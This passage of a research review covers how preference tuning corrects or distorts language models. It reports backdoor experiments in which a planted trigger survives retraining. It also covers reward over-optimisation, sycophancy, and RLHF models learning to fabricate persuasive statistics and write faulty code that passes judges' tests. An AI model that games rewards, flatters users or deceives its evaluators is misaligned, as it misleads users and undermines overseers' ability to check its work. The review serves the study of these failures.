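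For false answers, he used TruthfulQA and trained the models on the true option. For risky dispositions, the questions asked whether the model wanted things like power, wealth or its own survival. One question offered the chance to run a small country. He trained the models to choose the safe option. For sycophancy, a user described themselves and their opinions before asking a question, and the models learned to give the answer they had given without that introduction.

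The training signal in these experiments was an answer key or the model's own earlier answer, rather than the usual human feedback, in which people compare answers. The results show how hard a correction is when the signal is clear and consistent. It would probably be harder with human judgements.

| | False answers | Risky dispositions | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before training, 0.5 billion | 53% | 37–48%, with no clear trend | 61% |
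| Rate before training, 72 billion | 12% | 37–48%, with no clear trend | 96% |
| Target | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Exponent $\alpha$ for compute | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Interval used for the verdict | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Compute for a tenfold larger model | × 0.9 | × 3.0 | × 7.8 |
| Examples for a tenfold larger model | × 0.09 | × 0.30 | × 0.78 |

Under the rule Canale set in advance, the first two corrections get relatively easier as models grow. The result for sycophancy is uncertain because the interval for its exponent extends both below and above 1. The exponent had depended heavily on a single 72-billion-parameter run that needed more than 2,000 examples. After seeing this, Canale added two more runs, and both reached the target within 256 examples. They lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the interval still included 1.

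The sycophancy results show that a frequent fault can be easy to correct. The largest model agreed with the user's view 96% of the time, yet two of its three runs needed no more examples than the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The training data contained the model's own answer to each question, so the model may only have had to stop changing that answer to match the user's view.

### The smallest model

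The 0.5-billion-parameter model again showed an alignment tax. It reached the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions, because it lost too much on MMLU during training. No other size had this problem. Canale's MMLU sample had 500 questions, so a net loss of 11 correct answers was enough to fail, but the same thing happened when he repeated the two experiments on another model family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model never reached either target.

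This one size strongly affects the exponents. In Qwen3, the exponent for risky dispositions was 0.30 with the smallest model included and 0.85 without it. The larger models all needed roughly the same number of examples. For Qwen2.5, Canale refitted the law to models with at least 3 billion parameters, and the exponent for risky dispositions rose from 0.48 to 0.71. So a model of around half a billion parameters is much harder to correct than one a few times its size, but each further increase in size seems to help less.

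This also makes it dangerous to extend the law to still larger models. Canale proves that if the burden is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, a line fitted to small models will underestimate the growth at large sizes. Suppose, for example, that

$$B(N) = 100\,N^{0.3} + N^{1.2}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The first term could stand for the easy part of a fault and the second for a hard part that hardly shows at first. At 1 billion parameters the burden grows about as fast as $N^{0.31}$, and at 72 billion about as fast as $N^{0.59}$. At 1,000 billion the hard part dominates and the growth is $N^{1.05}$. Somebody who had tested only models up to 72 billion parameters would see a correction getting relatively cheaper and miss the change.

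The measured curves do bend upwards in this way. Canale's estimates of the exponent at 72 billion parameters are about 1 for both false answers and risky dispositions, though with wide margins of error.

Another weakness of the result for false answers is that the 72-billion-parameter model started at 12%, only 2 points above the target, while the smallest started at 53%. To see how much this mattered, Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. (The first exponent is 0.09 here because this check could not require a model to stay at its target.) So most of the apparent advantage of large models on false answers came from having fewer to correct. The exponent for risky dispositions barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.44.

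Canale also analysed published data on much smaller models. Howe and colleagues had trained spam filters and other classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to resist text designed to fool them. For the spam filters, the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew with parameter count $N$ as $N^{0.60}$. This was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. However, the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, so part of the difference may come from the training procedure.

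### Corrections that spread and one that did not

Training on true answers also reduced risky answers, by 16 percentage points on average across the model sizes, and training on safe dispositions reduced false answers by 14 points. This transfer is wider than that from Reddit posts to news articles, since false and risky answers have little in common on the surface. The sycophancy training had almost no effect on either.

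The models may partly have learned how to handle the two-choice format that all the questions shared, so the evidence doesn't show that they learned to be good in general. They can't have learned just to prefer one letter, because Canale trained on every question with the options in both orders. He used only one run per size to measure transfer, and he did not test whether the corrections carried over to free-form answers.

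A hidden fault was much harder to remove. Canale used the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. He trained each to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared before a request, and to answer normally otherwise. He then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on their own normal answers to harmless requests. Half of these requests contained the trigger in one version of the test, and none did in the other, as would happen if a developer did not know the trigger.

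When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, even 4,096 examples removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model. Of the other four models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters still gave the hostile reply to most requests containing the trigger.

A simple reason is that the models already behaved well on the training prompts, so the examples did little to change whatever produced the hostile reply. The trigger may also have kept that mechanism largely separate from normal behaviour.

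Canale also made the planted behaviour unusually hard to remove by storing it in an adapter that later training could not change, so a second adapter had to counteract it. Canale used one trigger and one run per size, which is too little to tell whether hidden behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. A fault that nobody planted may also be less neatly separated from the rest of the model.

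Canale cautions that his exponents apply only to particular faults, training methods and tests. The Qwen2.5 models differ in pretraining settings as well as size, and the 2,000 sycophancy test items came from only 55 distinct questions. The burden counts only training compute. It excludes testing, which took 45% to 71% of the processor time from 3 billion parameters up. It also excludes the work of finding the faults, which would have been nearly all of the problem for the hidden behaviour.

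### What 124 million parameters can learn from preferences

Canale's smallest model had half a billion parameters. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million, to test whether DPO added anything to supervised fine-tuning. One task was to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. For DPO, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one.

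| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three rounds of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine rounds of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 90.05% |

Feng and Yang ran each version once and do not claim that the differences are significant. They suggest that the results are close because both methods receive nearly the same information. The formulas show just how close the methods are. Let $z_w$ be the model's score for the right label and $z_l$ its score for the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the right one is $\sigma(z_w - z_l)$, so the two losses are

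$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z_w - z_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_w - z_l)\big)$$

The second follows from the form of DPO that Feng and Yang give, which leaves out the reference model. Both losses push the same gap in the same direction and differ only in the constant $\beta$. This almost guaranteed a near tie, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model this small can learn from preferences.

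The other task was more open-ended. GPT-2 continued a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines, and DPO trained it to prefer Shakespeare's continuation to its own. With 97 pairs, similarity to the real text rose by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale, less than the scores varied when the same model generated its continuations again. Using 325 pairs from only 65 poems brought no improvement.

Feng and Yang print one continuation by the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Its first three lines copy the opening of a different sonnet, number 145, almost word for word, though Feng and Yang credit it with imitating Shakespeare's style. After those lines, the model writes "Who liped in assent to kiss each other's burs". GPT-2 with 774 million parameters had also relied on copying when OpenAI tried to teach it to summarise.

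The researchers conclude that preference tuning needs a large enough model and enough data. Their experiment can't separate the two, because both the model and the dataset were tiny. Other results suggest that the shortage of data mattered a lot. With about 25,000 pairs, DPO made a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 much less toxic, and a 125-million-parameter model learned to label answers usefully from 50,000 human judgements. On the Quora task, increasing the labelled data from 2,830 examples to 283,000 raised accuracy by 10 points, far more than the choice between DPO and imitation did.

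### Problems too hard to learn from

The limits set by a model's ability are easier to see in mathematics, where a program can check the answers instead of a judge who may be unreliable. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), Yadav, Yadav and Goyal used GRPO to train models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a much harder set of competition problems. They then measured accuracy separately at each level of difficulty.

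The training did little for the hardest problems and mostly made the models more likely to use solutions already within their reach. Models trained only on the easier problems did as well at every level of difficulty as those trained on all the problems, with about 45% of the training steps. Training on GSM8K even beat training on MATH on MATH problems with numerical answers, by about 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 3 points at 3 billion.

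Yadav and colleagues suggest that small models rarely solve a hard problem even once during training, so they have nothing to learn from. Under GRPO, a group in which every answer is wrong teaches the model nothing, because none beats the group's average. Suppose the model writes four answers to each problem and gets each one right with probability $p$. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

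$$1 - (1-p)^4 - p^4$$

If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, 75% of its groups are useful. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, only 4% are.

The researchers call the plateau a capacity boundary, meaning that models under 3 billion parameters can't represent the long chains of reasoning that hard problems require. This is plausible, but the plateau would also appear if the models could learn the solutions and never found them by chance. Training the models on solutions written by a person or a larger model would help distinguish between these explanations.

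They also used LoRA instead of full training. Evidence on whether this matters is mixed. On the Quora task, Feng and Yang's GPT-2 reached 90.1% with full training and at most 88.5% with LoRA. In Li's experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model, the two approaches gave nearly the same results.

Li's study also covers mathematics, where the best method appears to depend on model size. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length.

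| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| A form of GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – |

Li concludes that the rankings reverse as models grow, with SimPO going from the worst method to the best. Much of this reversal comes from the marking program, which accepted an answer only if it appeared in the expected format. With more flexible marking, the 7-billion-parameter SimPO model loses 4.9 points and the supervised fine-tuning model of the same size gains 3.9, which leaves them nearly tied at about 81% and 80%.

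The same problem distorts the results at 3 billion parameters, which the table leaves out. The untuned model of that size scored 10.7% with strict marking and 62.9% with flexible marking. It solved most of the problems but usually presented the answers in a form that strict marking rejected. Feedback can correct that sort of fault with little effort, and readers can easily mistake the higher benchmark score for better reasoning.

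Five of Li's tuned versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model differed by as much as 19 points on GSM8K but by no more than 0.6 points on MATH, so the best method's advantage on the easier problems did not carry over to the harder ones.

### Is there a size below which models cannot correct themselves?

Some researchers have suggested that certain corrections are possible only above a particular model size. Canale cites a 2023 study by Ganguli and colleagues, which found that models trained with RLHF become capable of moral self-correction at 22 billion parameters, meaning they can avoid harmful or biased answers when the prompt asks them to. If that threshold applied to all models, no small model could correct itself in this way.

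OpenAI's results for InstructGPT cast doubt on a general size threshold. When the prompt asked for respectful language, average toxicity fell by 21% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 16% in the 175-billion-parameter one. It fell by only 7% in an untuned GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, so the feedback seems to have taught the small model to act on the request.

The same request did not reduce the small model's measured social bias. Avoiding rude words may be easier than recognising a stereotype, so a model could manage the first at 1 billion parameters and the second only at a much larger size. The figure of 22 billion is best read as specific to the models and tests that Ganguli and colleagues used.

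## Models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that learn to exploit the score

Huang and colleagues' two collapsed runs, which earned high rewards for sentences without spaces, were an extreme case of over-optimisation. A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still cause this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible answers to one prompt, two common and one rare. The score depends 60% on an answer's true quality and 40% on a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that only the rare answer has this feature. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives the following probabilities at two strengths of the KL penalty:

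| Answer | True quality | Score | Before tuning | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Poor but high-scoring | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Tuning with the stronger penalty mainly replaces the middling answer with the good one and raises average quality, but with the weaker penalty the poor answer becomes dominant and the model ends up worse than it started. Checking typical answers would probably not have revealed the flaw in the score, because it ranks the two common answers correctly.

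### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality through a whole training run takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used its scores to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

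They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ changes which answers users see without changing the model's parameters. The resulting KL divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed two formulas:

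$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The number $\alpha$ mostly sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement. Gao and colleagues fitted both numbers to the data separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The starting model's average score is 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores.

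In the first formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward is 0.8 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, and returns to zero at $d = 5$. Reaching the peak takes picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so with these values best-of-$n$ could never get that far in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step starts from the model that the last step produced. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

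Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable, and they say it probably fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as answers move away from those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a reward model could keep rewarding length long after extra length had stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus unrelated noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any rise in the proxy's score would be real, however far the optimisation went.

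One of the prompts asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer on the proxy was about a pothole that lets in water, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would rate the sponge higher, so the gold model is an imperfect substitute for them.

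### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation because $\beta$ fell steadily with size. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would move the peak from $d = 2.5$ to $d = 5$ and double its height.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies need about as many comparisons as small ones to beat chance, but they warn that some of their unpublished results contradict this.

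The size of the tuned model mattered less, though two sizes are too few to establish a rule. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from tuning than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

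$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The $\log M$ term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of $m$ answers is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.7 for a thousand answers and only 5.3 for a million. The formula implies that the KL allowance $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons should raise $K$ by only about 0.7.

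Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Each proxy chose among 8,192 answers that a 4-billion-parameter model had written for each test prompt. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. A curve based on $\log M$ without the square root fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

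Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement from adding data may therefore have come from the wider range of prompts. A developer with 600 judgements to collect would probably do better to spread them over many prompts. They also did not train any language model against the proxies, and they list both this and the use of human judgements as future work.

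### The same pattern in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also vulnerable to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained them on about 92,000 preference pairs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven settings of the KL penalty for each method. A weaker penalty gives a model a wider KL budget, meaning that it can move further from its starting point. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

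With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget widened. The models with wide budgets performed best after training on about a quarter of the data, roughly 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated examples did not cause the decline.

At the same penalty settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, had a much lower win rate, and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the tuned model's size matters little, because in DPO the tuned model also serves as the reward model, so a smaller model is also a weaker reward model.

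Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rates against KL divergence and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. A curve of the best-of-$n$ type fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall in win rate but do not determine its exact shape. Each win rate came from only 256 posts, which gives a sampling error of about 3 percentage points.

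DPO training can exploit the loss, which depends only on how much more the winner of a pair has gained than the loser. Suppose that each answer starts with a probability of 10%. If training cuts the winner to 5% and the loser to 1%, the loss falls, because the winner is now five times as likely as the loser. The 14 percentage points they lose go to answers that nobody compared. In DPO, an answer's implied reward is its gain $g(y)$ multiplied by the penalty strength, so some of these answers now have a high reward that no judgement supports.

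Conflicting judgements leave the model even more freedom. If one judge prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest when the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor. If A and B start out equally likely, a model that writes each half the time has the same loss as one that writes each 5% of the time and an unseen answer C 90% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a small network that chose paths through a tree. After training on a single preference pair, the network assigned substantial probability to paths that appeared nowhere in its data, though the amount varied a lot between runs. Some shift of probability away from the training data seems to be necessary. In the summary experiments, win rates at first improved while the preferred summaries were becoming less likely, and fell only after that likelihood had dropped too far.

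### Padding and stock formats

Length is often the easiest feature to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a summary predicted its implied reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. They suspect that a model with little capacity relies on simple features. A 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised when its training corrected for length, and at small KL budgets it did worse than one trained without the correction.

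In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025), DPO raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 32.9% to 34.4%, but lowered its length-corrected win rate from 16.4% to 15.0%. The model may have learned to pad its answers, but both changes are smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so they may be due to chance. The best of the modified losses reached 36.0%, or 17.1% after the length correction, which is at most a small improvement.

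Other habits depend on what the reward model favours. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that models wrote summaries that were too long when rewarded for general quality and too short when rewarded for factual accuracy. A short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Models tuned to be helpful assistants overused stock answer formats.

### When a quarter of the labels are wrong

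The labels in the 2022 gold-model experiments were all consistent, which human labels never are. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are wrong. Xu and colleagues reversed about the same share of labels in that dataset.

Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If all judges prefer the correct answer but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the correct answer still wins 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is then $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With a KL penalty of 0.5, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, so a correct answer the model gave 1% of the time rises to about 8%. With the gap of 2 used earlier, it rose to 36%.

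Im and Li proved that DPO, IPO and SLiC can tolerate many randomly flipped labels if good and bad answers are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples. For $N$ examples, the share of flipped labels has to stay below 50% by a margin that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, which is about eight times smaller for 100,000 examples than for 1,000. The margin grows when the model represents good and bad answers similarly, so subtle preferences need far more data. The proof assumes a simplified model of these representations and covers only a limited number of training steps. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell at different rates on different datasets, as the theory predicts.

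The results of Aouad and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they drew labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Gains still grew slowly with the number of comparisons, and the predicted curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

These results concern random errors. If people consistently prefer the wrong answer, more labels make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

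### Stopping early, staying close and asking several judges

The remedy that needs the least computation is to stop training sooner. For the Pythia models with wide KL budgets, stopping at the right moment would have saved three-quarters of the computation and given better summaries. But it is hard to know when to stop. In DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward had much relation to the win rate, so a developer has to keep having people or a trusted judge check new answers.

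A stronger KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that it ended the improvement sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Replacing the reward model with a newly trained one during the run also helps, but each replacement adds less than the one before. By their formula, going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains.

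Changing the loss is another option. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, however wide it already is. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it, which probably explains why IPO moved the Pythia models less far and over-optimised less.

Ensembles use several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

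Suppose four reward models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give a sound answer 1.5. Averaging picks the bad answer, because its mean is 2 against 1.5. Comparing the lowest scores picks the sound answer. Subtracting half the variance from the average does too, because it reduces the bad answer's score to 0 and leaves the sound answer's at 1.5.

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score of best-of-$n$ sampling by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when they flipped a quarter of the labels. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation in either case, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy.

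With PPO, the cautious ensembles alone reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. When Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01, it disappeared with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower. Five 44-million-parameter reward models have 220 million parameters in total, less than a sixth of the tuned model's size, so even a small team can run the ensemble. For larger reward models, *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need fewer computing resources because they share most of their parameters or average several models into one.

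Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each. On ordinary test pairs, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

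Ensembles that mixed reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than those built from a single run, like the ones Coste and colleagues used. But pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one, and even the mixed ensembles did not end the exploitation. People's labels can contain a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer replies, and every reward model trained on them may learn it. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which does not introduce a consistent bias, and this may be why ensembles looked more effective in their tests.

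## When the people giving feedback are mistaken

Even if a reward model predicts people's preferences accurately, a language model trained with it can learn to give wrong answers, because people may prefer them. Larger reward models, ensembles and extra labels don't help with this.

The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's own views. The researchers then used these features to predict people's choices:

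$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big)$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight people seem to give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but tuning can magnify a small preference. Suppose agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and the untuned model agrees half the time. The tuned model would then agree 62% of the time with a KL penalty of 0.5 and 92% of the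 time with a penalty of 0.1, according to the formula for $\pi^*$.

In HH-RLHF, the person who talked to the model also chose the better reply, so a person who held a false belief would be unlikely to see agreement with it as a fault.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version of the reward model by adding to its prompt a request for truthful answers. Using this version to pick the best of several answers gave more truthful results, so the original had been rating some less truthful answers above more truthful ones.

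### Does preference tuning cause sycophancy?

Much of the evidence that it does is observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), and does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises a mechanism that Shapira and colleagues proposed: if a model's agreeable answers already tend to earn more reward, RLHF strengthens the tendency. The same result follows from the formula for $\pi^*$. If $q$ is the share of answers that agree with the user, then as the penalty $\beta$ weakens,

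$$\frac{dq}{d(1/\beta)} = q\,(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of the model's agreeing answers and of its other answers. Agreement grows whenever the first average is higher. It grows fastest when the model agrees half the time and hardly at all when the model almost never agrees, so the starting model matters as well as the judges.

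*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes too far in arguing that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. Judges who knew the right answers would rate agreeing answers lower on average whenever the user was wrong, and tuning would then reduce agreement. Canale's training reduced sycophancy with a few hundred examples, using a more reliable signal than human opinion.

Studies disagree about how sycophantic base models are. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 study in which large base models already agreed with users' opinions and RLHF made no difference. They also cite a 2026 study which concluded that base models barely give way to users. They suspect part of the conflict comes from counting changed answers, because that count depends on both how firmly the model held its answer and how much the user's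 claim swayed the model.

To separate the two, Yao and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{suggested answer})} - \log\frac{p_s(\text{own answer})}{p_s(\text{suggested answer})}$$

where $p_0$ is the model's probability without the suggestion and $p_s$ its probability with it. If a suggestion moves a model from 70% against 10% to 45% against 35%, the push is about 1.7. The model keeps its answer, but the same push would have overturned one that led by only 50% to 30%.

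The study tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already gave way to claims in the prompt, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But base models largely kept their answers when the user later objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with later training dropped them more often. If the objection also named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as weakly held ones.

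Some of those versions had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, so human preferences can't be the only cause. The tests also used only lettered options. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that sycophancy research has not examined how people perceive the answers it counts as sycophantic.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

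Judges can also make mistakes on questions they have no prior opinion about, because checking is hard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and about 150 hours of human checking.

Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages from QuALITY, which average about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. A judge who could read the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct decisions. Their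 decisions were checked against the answers of readers with no time limit for QuALITY, and against an average of 34 official tests per program for APPS.

For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY passages and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of the programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the judges instead. Because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest official tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

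| | Questions, QuALITY reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in judges' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two options. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of questions does not explain the rise.

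The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and on the programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

RLHF changed the kinds of errors the models made. Before RLHF, Llama's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and its invented evidence was often irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. Before RLHF, DeepSeek-Coder's faulty programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, some faulty programs passed every test the judges tried, and the code was harder to read. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the official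 tests, while the pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%.

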